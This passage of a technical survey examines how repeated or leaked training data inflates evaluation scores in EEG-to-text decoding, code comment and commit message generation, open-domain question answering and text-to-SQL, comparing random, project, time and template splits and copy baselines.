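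Jo and colleagues suggest that the models memorise patterns in the training text. The models had picked up something closer to the text's general style. They were not recalling repeated targets, because the test sentences were new. When the models generated text freely, their outputs often began with "He was", whatever the target, and ZuCo contains many biographical sentences from Wikipedia.

A noise test can't identify the cause of a high score, because noise will do as well as EEG if the model has memorised the test sentences or if it is guessing each word of a new sentence from the correct preceding words. Researchers can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. They can test on new text to remove the repeated sentences, or make the model continue from its own output to remove the correct preceding words.

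The two papers do not agree completely. On Yin and colleagues' clean split, shuffling the recordings lowered the score of Wang and Ji's model by 5.8 points, while Jo and colleagues found no drop with noise. The two papers' teacher-forced scores on new sentences were also far apart, at 24.5 and 39.3, although the free-running scores were almost equal. The clean split also separates people and has less training data, but neither paper explains the difference. Later tests on ZuCo mostly agree with Jo and colleagues, so the 5.8-point drop is weak evidence that the model was decoding anything.

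### Did the original ZuCo split keep sentences apart?

In the original EEG study, Wang and Ji report dividing the data for each reading task by unique sentence, in the proportions 80, 10 and 10 per cent, so that the test sentences were "totally unseen". *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) and Feng and colleagues describe the same split, and Feng and colleagues add that the same 30 people appear in all three sets. Yin and colleagues cite Wang and Ji among the studies with leaky splits. Their stricter definition of leakage includes sharing people between sets, but this does not repeat any target sentences.

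The scores also fit this account. Wang and Ji's best model had a BLEU-1 of 40.1 and a BLEU-4 of 6.8. When Yin and colleagues trained the same design on splits with repeated sentences, BLEU-4 was between 16 and 23. Jo and colleagues used the same combination of reading tasks as Wang and Ji's best model, and got a BLEU-1 of 41.6 and a BLEU-4 of 8.4 from a model that had only ever received noise. Teacher forcing is therefore enough to explain Wang and Ji's scores.

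Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Escaping the BLEU Trap* that some ZuCo texts recur in different reading tasks and in both versions of the dataset. They put all of these texts in the training set. In the original split, Wang and Ji divided each task separately, so a sentence that occurs in two tasks could have ended up in the training set for one and the test set for the other. The low BLEU-4 suggests that this did not happen often enough to matter much.

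Xi and colleagues instead split the ZuCo recordings roughly at random, citing the small number of samples. With nine recordings per sentence, this would have put nearly every test sentence in the training set as well. The test sentences in a ZuCo study can therefore be all new or almost all repeated, and readers have to look up the split in each paper.

### Do the recordings contribute anything?

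Papers were still reporting teacher-forced scores a year after Jo and colleagues published their criticism. In *EEG-to-Text Translation*, Murad, Dahal and Rahimi (2025) kept the training and test sentences separate and reported scores for their model, R1 Translator, with and without teacher forcing, but the abstract quotes the teacher-forced ones. On the first version of ZuCo, R1 Translator's BLEU-1 was 38.6 with teacher forcing and 12.2 without, compared with 38.0 and 14.1 for Wang and Ji's design. On this measure, R1 Translator did better only when it was given the correct words.

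*Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis* (*Scientific Reports*, December 2025) reported that many EEG-to-text models do at least as well on noise as on EEG. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (July 2026) extended the test to eight models on ZuCo and found no statistically significant difference between their performance on EEG and on noise.

The July paper attributes part of the problem to the ZuCo dataset. A person's EEG signals drift over hours and days, and ZuCo doesn't have the same person read a sentence repeatedly in different sessions, so a model has little chance to learn which parts of the signal belong to the sentence. The researchers built a benchmark called COFETT to address this. Over eight days, two participants read short Chinese sentences and then silently recalled them, with either 4 or 16 repetitions of each sentence. The models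 converted each recording into an embedding, a vector that represents meaning, rather than generating text. The score was the correlation between this embedding and that of the correct sentence.

With this method, the eight models reached correlations of 0.09 to 0.17 on EEG and 0.01 to 0.07 on noise, so the recordings evidently carried some information about the sentences. However, the training and test recordings came from different sessions of the same participant, and the test sentences were deliberately repeated from training. When the researchers replaced the repeated sentences with new ones, every model's correlation fell to within 0.01 of its score on noise.

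COFETT therefore provides evidence that a model can recognise a sentence that the same person has thought before. *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a September 2026 survey, also says that COFETT does not establish that a model can generate new sentences. Recognition could still help a patient who needs a fixed list of phrases. The repeated sentences do not make the result spurious, because a model that ignored the recordings would have scored the same on noise. Showing that open-ended EEG-to-text decoding is feasible would require a test on new sentences.

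The researchers also found that the correlation rose as they added more of the test sentences to the training data, but stopped rising when they added other sentences. They attribute this to a difference in subject matter, but one would also expect it if the model was learning to recognise particular sentences.

The COFETT recordings also help explain why a decoder might fail to find a stored sentence from a new person's EEG. On one measure of similarity (higher means more alike), two people's recordings scored 14.3 for the same sentence and 14.8 for different sentences. One person's recordings of different sentences on different days scored 17.7. The person influenced the signal much more than the sentence did, at least for these two participants.

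The best evidence on new sentences comes from Wang and colleagues. Their model, SemKey, uses the EEG to predict a sentence's topic, sentiment, length and predictability, then gives these predictions to a language model along with the EEG vectors. They split ZuCo by unique text and had the model generate each sentence without seeing the correct preceding words. They counted an output as correct if its embedding was closer to the correct sentence than to 23 others. SemKey succeeded 16.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.2 per cent by chance. As they mixed more noise into the input, the rate fell steadily, to 11.1 per cent when the input was half noise and to chance when it was all noise.

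This is well above chance, but it doesn't require the model to decode many words. Suppose a model can identify which of k groups a sentence belongs to and picks at random within that group. A group that makes up a share p of the sentences will contain about 24p of the 24 candidates, so the model will pick correctly about once in 24p attempts. Averaged over all the sentences, the success rate is roughly k/24. Four groups, such as two topics with two kinds of sentiment each, would give 16.7 per cent. SemKey predicted the topic correctly 84 per cent of the time and the sentiment 91 per cent of the time, but its outputs contained only 2.7 per cent of the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the targets.

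BLEU scores did not reflect even this modest progress. In the same study, Wang and Ji's model, running freely, produced the same sentence for every recording and identified the correct sentence at chance level. It still had the highest BLEU-1 against the original sentences, 11.9 compared with 9.0 for SemKey. Scores also depend on which reference sentences are used. GLIM, another recent model, scored 7.8 against the original sentences and 26.3 when Wang and colleagues also accepted paraphrases.

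Some of SemKey's success may not come from brain activity. Its encoder also receives labels for the participant and the dataset, and everyone in the second version of ZuCo read only Wikipedia text, so the labels alone provide some information about the topic. The test with increasing noise may not rule this out, because Wang and colleagues describe adding the noise to the EEG embeddings, where it could have masked the labels too. A better check would swap recordings between sentences that the same person read and leave the labels unchanged.

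## Code comments and commit messages: copied text within and across projects

Sentences repeat in brain-to-text datasets because researchers play the same recording to many people, but in software datasets, programmers and their tools produce the repeats. Researchers have studied these repeats in two tasks. In code summarisation, a model reads a function, a named block of code that does one job, and writes a one-line comment describing it. In commit message generation, the model reads a commit, a set of changes that a programmer saves to a project's history, and writes its short message. Datasets for both tasks come mostly from GitHub, a website that hosts software projects.

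### Why the text repeats

Programmers often write several versions of a function that do the same job for different kinds of input. These overloaded functions share a name and often a comment. Programmers also copy code between projects. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (Hernández López, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 4.5 million GitHub projects in which 70 per cent of the code consisted of clones of earlier files. Some programs generate code and attach the same comments each time.

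Even comments that people write themselves tend to follow a few patterns. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (Gros, Sezhiyan and colleagues, 2020) compared several comment datasets with the English half of a German-English translation dataset. The frequencies of single words were similar, but the comments repeated three-word phrases, such as "factory method for" and "delegates to the", far more often. Replacing the most common of these phrases with random tokens lowered BLEU more for comments than for translations. A model can therefore gain BLEU points from stock phrases without recalling a whole comment.

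Commit messages repeat too. Programmers reuse phrases such as "update changelog", and bots, which are programs that make routine changes, fill in a template.

### A model that copied its best messages

In 2017, Jiang, Armaly and McMillan trained a neural translation model to turn code changes into commit messages and reported a BLEU score of 31.92. They had collected 2 million commits from 1,000 popular Java projects, kept about 32,000 short ones whose messages began with a verb and its object, and split these at random. In the resulting dataset, CommitGen, 29 per cent of test messages also occur in the training set.

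In *Neural-machine-translation-based commit message generation*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2018) investigated why the model did so well. Two raters compared 200 of the model's messages with the references and judged 71 good. For 70 of those 71, the training set contained a nearly identical message attached to a similar code change.

For 37 per cent of the good messages, the reference was also easy to match, because it came from a bot or said only something trivial, such as that a file had changed. Such messages made up about 16 per cent of the dataset, and most came from a single bot. When Liu and colleagues removed them and retrained the model, its BLEU score fell to 14.19.

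They then built the copy baseline NNGen. It finds the five training changes whose word counts are most similar to those of the new change, picks the one with the highest BLEU similarity, and returns its message. NNGen did better than the neural model on both versions of the dataset:

| Dataset | Model | BLEU | Precision, single words | Precision, runs of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Neural model | 31.92 | 38.1 | 29.7 |
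| Original | NNGen | 38.55 | 44.6 | 37.2 |
| Cleaned | Neural model | 14.19 | 24.8 | 9.9 |
| Cleaned | NNGen | 16.42 | 27.6 | 11.8 |

On the original data, the neural model's precision for four-word sequences was 78 per cent of its precision for single words, which suggests that many of its messages were copied whole. After the data was cleaned, the figure was 40 per cent.

Six PhD students also rated both systems' messages from 0 to 4, using the cleaned data. NNGen averaged 1.46 and the neural model 1.34, so neither was good. The neural model had the higher average rating on 30 commits. On 20 of these, both messages were poor and the neural model had only got the opening verb right. On nine of the other ten, its message was identical to a training message apart from capital letters, so it had copied from a better source than NNGen had. The remaining message was "Prepare release HikariCP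 - 1.3.9", which apparently followed a pattern the model had learned from other releases, but the correct version number was 1.3.8.

Liu and colleagues cleaned the training and test data together, so the fall from 31.92 to 14.19 has two possible causes. The new test set had fewer easy items, but the model also had less training data, which they acknowledge may explain part of the fall. Tao and colleagues later separated the two effects. Removing the easy items only from the test set lowered the model's smoothed BLEU score from 31.11 to 19.09. Cleaning the training data as well raised it to 21.60, so the whole fall came from removing the easy test items.

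About 470 of the 479 removed messages were repeated targets. By Tao and colleagues' percentages, about 874 of the 3,000 original test messages also occurred in training, compared with about 404 of the 2,521 that remained. Because 16 per cent of the cleaned test messages were still repeats, even the score of 14.19 may be partly due to recall.

### Splitting by function and by project

Unlike cleaning, which removes particular messages, a grouped split changes which projects the model trains on. LeClair and McMillan (2019), in *Recommendations for Datasets for Source Code Summarization*, measured the effect of grouping on 2.1 million Java functions from more than 28,000 projects. They split the data four times by assigning each function at random and four times by keeping all of a project's functions together, then trained the same type of neural network on each split.

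The average BLEU score was 23.02 when the data was split by function and 17.41 when it was split by project. Every split by function scored higher (20.97 to 23.74) than every split by project (16.73 to 17.99), so the difference was not due to a lucky split. LeClair and McMillan call the increase of nearly a third "false", because a model describing a new project's code will not have trained on other functions from that project.

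They normally removed automatically generated code by searching for the phrase "generated by", but they also tested leaving it in. This raised the average for the project splits only to about 18. The four scores were more spread out, from 15.66 to 19.11, because some projects contain much more generated code than others.

LeClair and McMillan suggest that the scores may be higher because splitting by function can put overloaded functions in both the training and test sets, and because functions from the same project share vocabulary and code patterns. The model may be repeating a training comment in the first case and writing a new one with familiar words in the second. LeClair and McMillan did not count how many test comments also occurred in the training set.

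### Near-copies or shared vocabulary?

*On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence for separating the two. The researchers trained five models on CodeSearchNet, which includes about 496,000 Java functions with comments and whose creators had already removed duplicates. They split the data by function, by class and by project. A class is a group of related functions within a project, and overloaded functions usually belong to the same class.

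The table gives the BLEU scores, averaged over sentences, and the share of words missing from the models' vocabulary. That share applies to all the models except Deepcom, which represents code differently.

| Model | By function | By class | By project |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeNN | 12.71 | 9.57 | 3.32 |
| Deepcom | 7.85 | 6.14 | 1.98 |
| Astattgru | 15.83 | 11.72 | 6.86 |
| Rencos | 19.56 | 14.37 | 6.65 |
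| NCS | 25.17 | 17.96 | 6.66 |
| Missing words | 34.0% | 35.4% | 48.7% |

The five models lost an average of 4.3 points when each class stayed within one dataset split, and another 6.9 points when each project did. The training sets were almost the same size, so a lack of data cannot explain the losses.

Keeping classes together cut scores by about a quarter but hardly changed the share of missing words, so unfamiliar vocabulary seems a poor explanation for this first drop. The loss of near-copies, such as overloaded functions, seems a better one. Keeping projects together raised the share of missing words by 13 percentage points, so vocabulary probably matters more for the second drop. But a project can also reuse code and comments in several classes, and splitting by project removes those repeats too.

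Ahmed and Devanbu (2022), in *Learning code summarization from a small and local dataset*, measured the shared vocabulary. For each of five Java projects, they collected the names used in the oldest 100 functions and in the next 100. They then divided the number of names that two groups shared by the number of distinct names across both. The result was between 0.10 and 0.19 for two groups from the same project, and between 0.03 and 0.08 for groups from different projects. So a model trained on a project's earlier functions can learn names that will help it describe later functions, even if no comment is repeated.

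Shi and colleagues report that the ranking of the models remains "basically unchanged" across the splits, and conclude that one split is enough for comparing models. NCS did come first or close to first in each case, but its lead over Rencos was 5.6 points with a split by function and practically zero with a split by project. On Funcom, the dataset that LeClair and McMillan used, Rencos led Astattgru by 2.1 points with a split by function and trailed it by 0.1 with a split by project. A developer who wants a model for new projects would therefore learn little from the differences between models on a split by function.

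### Exact copies in TL-CodeSum

Exact copies can have an even larger effect. TL-CodeSum is a dataset of 87,136 Java functions and comments that its creators shuffled and split at random. Shi and colleagues found that about 20 per cent of its code consisted of exact duplicates. They removed the duplicated items from the test set, which reduced it from 8,714 functions to 6,449, and left the training set as it was. The table gives corpus BLEU without smoothing:

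| Model | Original test set | Without duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Deepcom | 12.14 | 4.03 |
| CodeNN | 26.04 | 8.90 |
| Astattgru | 27.11 | 7.50 |
| NCS | 36.89 | 18.37 |
| Rencos | 41.01 | 22.98 |

The duplicates made up only 26 per cent of the test items, but removing them cut the scores of three models by about two thirds. It also moved Astattgru from ahead of CodeNN to behind it. Some of the duplicated functions may have been easier to describe anyway, so these differences do not measure memorisation exactly.

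Shi and colleagues also added varying numbers of training items to the clean test set. All five models scored higher as the share of copies rose. Rencos gained a great deal, probably because it looks up similar training code when writing a comment.

When both the code and its comment are repeated, deleting duplicate rows is enough to remove the overlap. This would not remove most of the repeated messages in CommitGen, where only the message recurs.

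### Training on later commits

A random split of commits also lets a model train on changes that programmers made after the one in the test. Tao and colleagues tested the effect of this on 2.25 million commits in five programming languages. In one split they trained on the oldest 80 per cent of commits and tested on the newest 10 per cent. In another they kept projects separate. The table gives their smoothed BLEU scores, averaged over the five languages:

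| Model | Random split | Split by time | Split by project |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNGen | 17.82 | 9.86 | 5.97 |
| PtrGNCMsg | 16.74 | 12.98 | 8.61 |
| NMT | 14.18 | 8.41 | 6.46 |
| CommitGen | 14.12 | 6.82 | 5.83 |
| CoDiSum | 13.01 | 11.17 | 7.76 |

NNGen fell from first on the random split to third on the split by time, while CoDiSum rose from last to second. CoDiSum leaves out commits that do not change source code. Many stock messages belong to such commits, so CoDiSum may have had fewer stock messages to learn.

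The change in ranking varied by language. When the data was split by project, NNGen still scored highest for C#, at 9.89, while CoDiSum scored highest for Java, at 10.23. When Tao and colleagues split the data by time, NNGen's score fell most for C#, from 22.92 to 7.83. A split by time can lower scores both because projects take up new subjects and because fewer messages recur, and the study did not measure these effects separately.

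### A tool that already knows the project

Splitting by project could make the test too hard for a comment generator in a code editor. The editor has the programmer's existing code and comments, so a model can legitimately learn from them. LeClair and McMillan accept this as long as the training code is older than the test code. If a programmer asks for a comment at the 75th revision of a project that eventually has 100, the model may train on revisions 1 to 74 but not on revisions 76 to 100.

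Ahmed and Devanbu followed this rule for 34 Java and Python projects. They dated each function by its oldest surviving line, trained on roughly the oldest 80 per cent, and drew the validation and test sets from the rest. Functions with the same date stayed on the same side of the split between training and later data, so overloaded functions that a programmer added together could not leak across it. They trained their best system first on many projects in several languages, then on the older code of the project being tested. It scored about 3.7 BLEU points higher than CodeT5, a strong model at the time. The two systems had different designs and earlier training, so the project's own code may account for only part of that lead.

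Tao and colleagues made a more direct comparison for commit messages. They took one project in each of the five languages and trained the same model on other projects, on the project itself, or on both. The average scores were 3.57, 14.45 and 17.02 respectively. Most of the gain from adding other projects' data came from the C# project, where the score rose from 28.82 to 40.04. The average for the other four rose only from about 10.9 to 11.3.

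Even when a model is trained only on older code, some test targets can repeat text from the training data. If a programmer wrote "Fix typo" in January and again in June, a model trained on the January message can recall it in June. This is useful in an editor tool because people repeat such messages. The score measures how well the tool serves an existing project, including its repetitive work, and should not be compared with a score for unseen projects. A baseline that only copies from the same older data would show how much of the work needs a generative model.

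### Copies between projects and between datasets

Test targets can repeat training targets even when the two sets come from different projects, because programmers copy code from one project to another. Gros and colleagues tested a copy baseline on a comment dataset that its creators had divided into ten parts, each with training and test functions from different projects. The baseline, an ordinary search engine with its default settings, averaged 32.7 BLEU, compared with 38.2 for the best neural model. Its scores for individual parts ranged from 20.6 to 48.4. Shi and colleagues later found that a bug in the smoothing method used by this version of BLEU raises scores, so the figures are probably too high. Even so, the wide range suggests that the amount of copied text depends heavily on which projects are in the test set.

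On other datasets, the same baseline outscored a neural model, by 45.6 to 44.6 and 27.6 to 14.0. In German-English translation it scored only 2.2, against 42.7 for a neural system. Copying evidently works much better for code comments than for ordinary translation.

A model can also see test functions during pretraining. Developers have used CodeSearchNet to pretrain several code models, including CodeT5, and Hernández López and colleagues searched it for near-duplicates of functions in five fine-tuning datasets. They found them for 22.8 per cent of CodeTrans (a dataset for translating Java into C#), 15.0 per cent of Python-150 (a Python comment dataset) and 13.8 per cent of TL-CodeSum, but for less than 5 per cent of Funcom.

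To measure the effect, they pretrained one model on data that included the duplicates and another on the same amount of data without them. They fine-tuned both in the same way and compared them on the test functions with duplicates in the pretraining data. They repeated this with two cheaper forms of fine-tuning. LoRA trains small added matrices, and prefix tuning trains only extra vectors that go into each layer of the model. Neither changes the original weights. The table gives the advantage in BLEU points of the model that had seen the duplicates:

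| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C# | 0.14 | 0.96 | 11.25 |
| Python comments | 0.17 | 0.86 | 1.19 |
| Java comments (TL-CodeSum) | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The first two results for full fine-tuning were too small to be statistically significant. Hernández López and colleagues suggest that updating all the weights partly erases what a model memorised in pretraining, while methods that train fewer parameters preserve more of it. For comments, the effect on a published score would be small either way. The affected functions make up 13.6 per cent of the TL-CodeSum test set, so an advantage of 1.25 points on them would raise the overall score by roughly 0.2 points. By comparison, duplicates inside TL-CodeSum raised scores by 8 to 20 points.

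The pretraining data contained only Java and Python, so the large figure for Java to C# cannot come from recalling the C# targets. The model had seen the Java inputs, and much C# code looks similar to the Java version.

### Newer datasets and recent studies

Researchers kept using the older datasets for years after these problems became known. *CommitBench* (Schall, Czinczoll and de Melo, 2024) still described CommitGen as the most used dataset for commit messages. In the same year, Hernández López and colleagues ran their experiments on TL-CodeSum, though they removed its internal duplicates first.

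Schall and colleagues built a replacement dataset from 1.66 million commits in about 72,000 projects. They removed bot commits, common trivial messages and any message shorter than eight tokens, which should exclude many stock phrases. They also removed commits with identical code changes, but not commits with different changes and the same message. They split the data at random, so some test messages may also appear in the training set.

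NNGen still had the highest BLEU score on the new dataset, at 9.6. The larger version of CodeTrans (a model pretrained on code, not the translation dataset of the same name) scored 5.3, but it beat NNGen on ROUGE-L by 22.1 to 14.6. On the original CommitGen data, NNGen beat CodeTrans on BLEU by 38.7 to 31.4. The 2018 finding that copying can beat a neural model therefore still held for a newer type of model, at least on BLEU.

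Recent research on leakage in code models has tended to focus on pretraining data and on models that write code. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) looks for overlap between 83 software engineering benchmarks and pretraining data. One experiment in *Chasing Shadows* (2025) tests whether language models saw existing commit messages in pretraining by having the models complete them. *SrDetection* (2026) trains code models on half of a benchmark to check whether its method can detect the leak.

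In *Keep Evaluation Fair* (September 2026), researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, a model that writes code, on a quarter of the items in two benchmarks and looked closely at two of the leaked items. The model failed both before fine-tuning and solved only one afterwards. Its code for both became closer to the reference solutions but didn't match them exactly. A score based on running the code would improve only for the solved item, while BLEU could rise for both.

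## Answers, database queries and summaries that recur under new inputs

A tool can be right to write "Fix typo" again, even though the message is in its training data. Outputs also recur naturally in question answering, where many questions have the same answer, and in text-to-SQL, where a model turns a question into a database query. News summaries rarely recur whole, but they share many phrases. In all three tasks, a model can get some test items right by reusing all or part of an output from its training data. Other items require new output, and an overall score does not separate the two kinds.

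### Repeated questions and repeated answers

Lewis and colleagues studied three datasets of factual questions. Natural Questions contains searches that people typed into Google, TriviaQA comes from trivia websites, and WebQuestions comes from a search engine's suggestions. The datasets' creators split the question-answer pairs at random, and no question appears twice with identical wording.

A program can find repeated answers, but reworded questions are harder to detect. Annotators therefore compared each of 1,000 test questions per dataset with up to 50 training questions that had similar answers, and marked any training questions with the same meaning.

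| Dataset | Question also in training, reworded | Answer also in training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 57.9% |

TriviaQA has the highest rate of repeated answers partly because it accepts an average of 13.7 versions of each answer, compared with 1.2 for Natural Questions, and a test answer counts as repeated if any version matches a training answer. In a sample of 100 repeated questions, 81 differed from a training question by only one or two words.

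Lewis and colleagues then scored several models separately on questions with a reworded copy in training, new questions with a repeated answer, and new questions with a new answer. BART and T5-11B are "closed-book" models, which answer from their weights alone. FiD, RAG and DPR are "open-book" models, which first retrieve passages from Wikipedia. The exact-match scores on Natural Questions were:

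| Model | Repeated question | Repeated answer only | New answer | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 | 51.4 |
| RAG | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 | 44.5 |
| DPR | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 | 41.3 |
| T5-11B | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 | 36.6 |
| BART | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 26.5 |
| Copy baseline, comparing vectors | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 26.7 |
| Copy baseline, comparing words | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 22.2 |

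BART's overall score can be roughly rebuilt from its parts, using the mixture formula with three groups instead of two. Repeated questions make up 32.5 per cent of the test set, new questions with repeated answers 31.1 per cent, and new answers 36.4 per cent:

0.325 × 67.6 + 0.311 × 10.2 + 0.364 × 0.8 ≈ 25.4

The result is slightly below the reported 26.5, probably because the annotators checked only 1,000 of the 3,610 test questions. By this calculation, repeated questions account for about 86 per cent of BART's score but only about 46 per cent of FiD's.

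The better copy baseline scored slightly higher than BART overall, although it can only give answers from the training set. It led on TriviaQA, by 28.9 to 26.7, while BART led on WebQuestions, by 27.4 to 26.4. Fine-tuning BART therefore brought very little gain over copying the answer to the most similar training question.

T5-11B was the best model on repeated questions and one of the worst on new answers. It would have ranked above FiD if reworded training questions had made up more than about four fifths of the test set.

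Some of the drop from repeated to new answers is unrelated to memorisation. Countries, numbers and famous people are common answers that are likely to recur, so the new answers tend to be rarer. Even FiD, which can read the answer in Wikipedia, scored less than half as well on new answers as on repeated questions. But it had trained on the same questions, so recall may have contributed to its drop too.

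A recent case supports the explanation based on difficulty. *FlexiSLM* (2026), which introduces a model for spoken conversation, reports that 20 per cent of the prompts in one spoken question set and 36 per cent in another exactly matched training prompts. Many were as easy as "What is the capital of Morocco?" Removing the matching prompts lowered the overall scores of most systems in the comparison, probably because they were easy questions.

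### Where a new answer comes from

A closed-book model must have learned who sang a particular song, because it cannot work it out. If the answer is absent from the fine-tuning data, the fact must come from pretraining. BART's score of 0.8 on new answers therefore suggests that it either had not stored these facts in pretraining or could not retrieve them after fine-tuning. The score is only weak evidence about BART's ability to compose text.

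Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, used nanochat, a family of small models with public pretraining data, to examine the role of pretraining. They searched that data for documents that answer each test question in Natural Questions, and found at least one for 66.2 per cent of the questions. Models with about 2 billion parameters answered 20 to 25 per cent of these questions correctly without any reference text. One of these models answered only 0.8 per cent correctly when the search had found no answer. Accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than 50 documents as for answers found in one to five. A model with 561 million parameters got fewer than 1 per cent right even when the answer was in its pretraining data, so a small model may fail on new answers for lack of capacity.

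An answer that is absent from the fine-tuning data can therefore still be very common in the pretraining data. When a current model's pretraining data is undisclosed, a high score on new answers shows that the model can produce facts beyond the fine-tuning set, but it doesn't show that the questions were absent from its training data.

New questions also differ in how far they depart from the training set. Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, broke questions into parts such as the question word, the verb and the named entities. Some test questions combined parts that had occurred only in separate training questions, while others named an entity that had never occurred in training. On Natural Questions, the exact-match scores were:

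| Model | Reworded training question | New combination | New entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 78.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| T5-11B | 81.5 | 17.5 | 12.6 |
| BART | 76.3 | 5.9 | 3.4 |

FiD found new entities easier than new combinations, presumably because it can look an entity up, and the closed-book models found them harder.

T5-11B gave an answer from the training set to 63 per cent of the questions with new combinations and 53 per cent of those with new entities. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that closed-book models often fall back on the answers to similar training questions. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a perfect model would also have given many training answers. By Lewis and colleagues' figures, about 46 per cent of the test questions without a reworded copy in the training set have a correct answer that appears there.

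Fine-tuning can also help models answer questions about entirely new facts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B improved on questions about invented events held out of its training data, and that simple overlap in words and names did not explain the gain. The model may instead have learned what kinds of answer such questions have.

### When two database queries count as the same

SQL is the standard language for retrieving data from a database. A text-to-SQL model receives a question, usually with a list of the database's tables and columns, and writes a query that finds the answer. Whether two queries count as repeats depends on which details a researcher masks before comparing them:

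| Masked parts | Query for "Which cities are in Alabama?" | Another question with the same masked query |
|---|---|---|
| None | SELECT name FROM city WHERE state = 'Alabama' | "List the cities of Alabama" |
| Values | SELECT name FROM city WHERE state = [value] | "Which cities are in Ohio?" |
| Values, tables and columns | SELECT [column] FROM [table] WHERE [column] = [value] | "Which courses does Professor Smith teach?" |

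Queries that match only after masking are near-duplicates, and the masking rule determines which queries count as similar. Researchers often call the masked query a template.

In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) turned queries into templates by masking values such as state names, but not tables or columns. They then compared two ways of splitting a dataset. The traditional question split assigns examples row by row, so the same template can appear in both the training and test sets. Their query split keeps all examples with the same template in the same set.

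The difference matters most when a dataset has many questions per template. Advising, a set of questions about university courses, has 4,570 questions but only 211 templates. GeoQuery, which covers US geography, has 877 questions and 246 templates.

Masking only the values can miss repetition. WikiSQL has 80,654 questions about Wikipedia tables and 77,840 different queries when only the values are masked, so a query split would change very little. But when Finegan-Dollak and colleagues also masked tables and columns, only 488 patterns remained, and one covered more than half of the dataset. In *LLMSQL* (2025), which updates WikiSQL for current language models, several small models reached more than 90 per cent accuracy after fine-tuning on a split close to the original. They had evidently learned to find the right column and value, but the result is weak evidence that they could write a query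 with an unfamiliar structure.

### Choosing a template or composing a query

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues built a baseline that only reuses query templates, to see how well a system could do without writing new queries. It chooses a template from the training set and decides which words in the question fill the gaps. They compared it with several neural models, including one that writes the query token by token and can copy words from the question. The table gives the percentage of correct queries for this model and the baseline. The second column gives the score the baseline would get if it always chose and filled the right template, which is in effect the share of test questions whose template appears in the training set.

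| Dataset | Limit for baseline, question split | Baseline, question split | Neural model, question split | Neural model, query split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 100 | 80 | 70 | 0 |
| ATIS (flights) | 69 | 46 | 51 | 32 |
| GeoQuery | 78 | 57 | 71 | 20 |
| Restaurants | 100 | 95 | 100 | 4 |
| Scholar (publications) | 84 | 52 | 59 | 5 |
| Academic (publications) | 11 | 0 | 81 | 74 |

The baseline necessarily scores zero on every query split. On the question split, it beat the neural model on Advising and came fairly close on most of the other datasets with many repeats. A good score on a question split therefore does not show that a model can compose a query.

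The neural model did well on both splits of Academic, which shows that a query split isn't impossibly hard. Few of the dataset's templates recur, so the two splits are similar. Its questions are also simple and regular, all beginning with "return me", followed by the information wanted and any conditions.

On the Advising query split, 675 of the model's 705 outputs were wrong but matched another query in the dataset except for the values. The model was still choosing from a list of queries that did not include the correct one. On the ATIS query split, it got 111 of 347 queries right, and 162 of its wrong outputs matched no query in the dataset. Some of these had only trivial errors, such as an extra comma, but others combined parts of known queries in new ways.

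The output language also affects repetition. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues retrained another system on versions of ATIS and GeoQuery that represent each question in a logical notation instead of SQL, and the type of split made little difference. They suggest that this notation stays closer to the wording of the question, so questions that share an SQL query can have different logical forms. The outputs would then repeat less, and the model would get more practice combining parts.

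### New databases and newer models

The survey *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (Deng, Chen and Zhang, 2022) notes that models trained on a single database can do fairly well by memorising query patterns. Spider, a 2018 dataset, partly avoids this by using different databases for training and testing. Table and column names in the test set are then largely new, but query structures can still recur.

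In *Do LLMs Align with My Task?*, Rafiei, Heisler and colleagues (2025) masked the tables, columns and values in database queries and compared the resulting templates. They found that 32 per cent of the distinct templates in BIRD's development set were also in its training set, even though the two sets use different databases. For Gretel, a synthetic dataset with 100,000 training examples, the figure was 61 per cent. It fell to 17 per cent when they cut Gretel's training set to about the size of BIRD's, so much of the overlap came from the amount of training data.

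Fine-tuning generally helped when the training queries resembled the test queries more closely than the model's outputs before fine-tuning did. Otherwise, it helped little or made the model worse. After training on BIRD, two models made new mistakes on Gretel because they had learned patterns from BIRD, such as counting the values in a column instead of all rows. Qwen2.5-Coder, the newest model family in the study, changed by less than 1 per cent, possibly because it had already learned most of the structures in pretraining.

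Researchers have also tested newer models on templates that are new to them. Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, used a corrected version of Spider and split it in three ways. The table gives the percentage of generated queries that returned the same result as the correct query:

| Model | New databases | New templates, known databases | Longer queries, known databases |
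|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B, fine-tuned | 70.9 | 73.8 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 73.1 | 69.7 | 36.1 |
| DAIL-SQL, a GPT-based system with training examples in the prompt | 76.5 | 86.0 | 66.4 |

These models can clearly produce queries with new structures, at least when the queries are no longer than those in training. The scores are much higher than most of those on the 2018 query splits, but the datasets and scoring differ. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues compared the text of the queries, while Somov and Tutubalina compared the results, and two different queries can return the same result, sometimes by chance. Somov and Tutubalina did not include a row-by-row split, so their results don't show how much repeated templates would have added to the scores.

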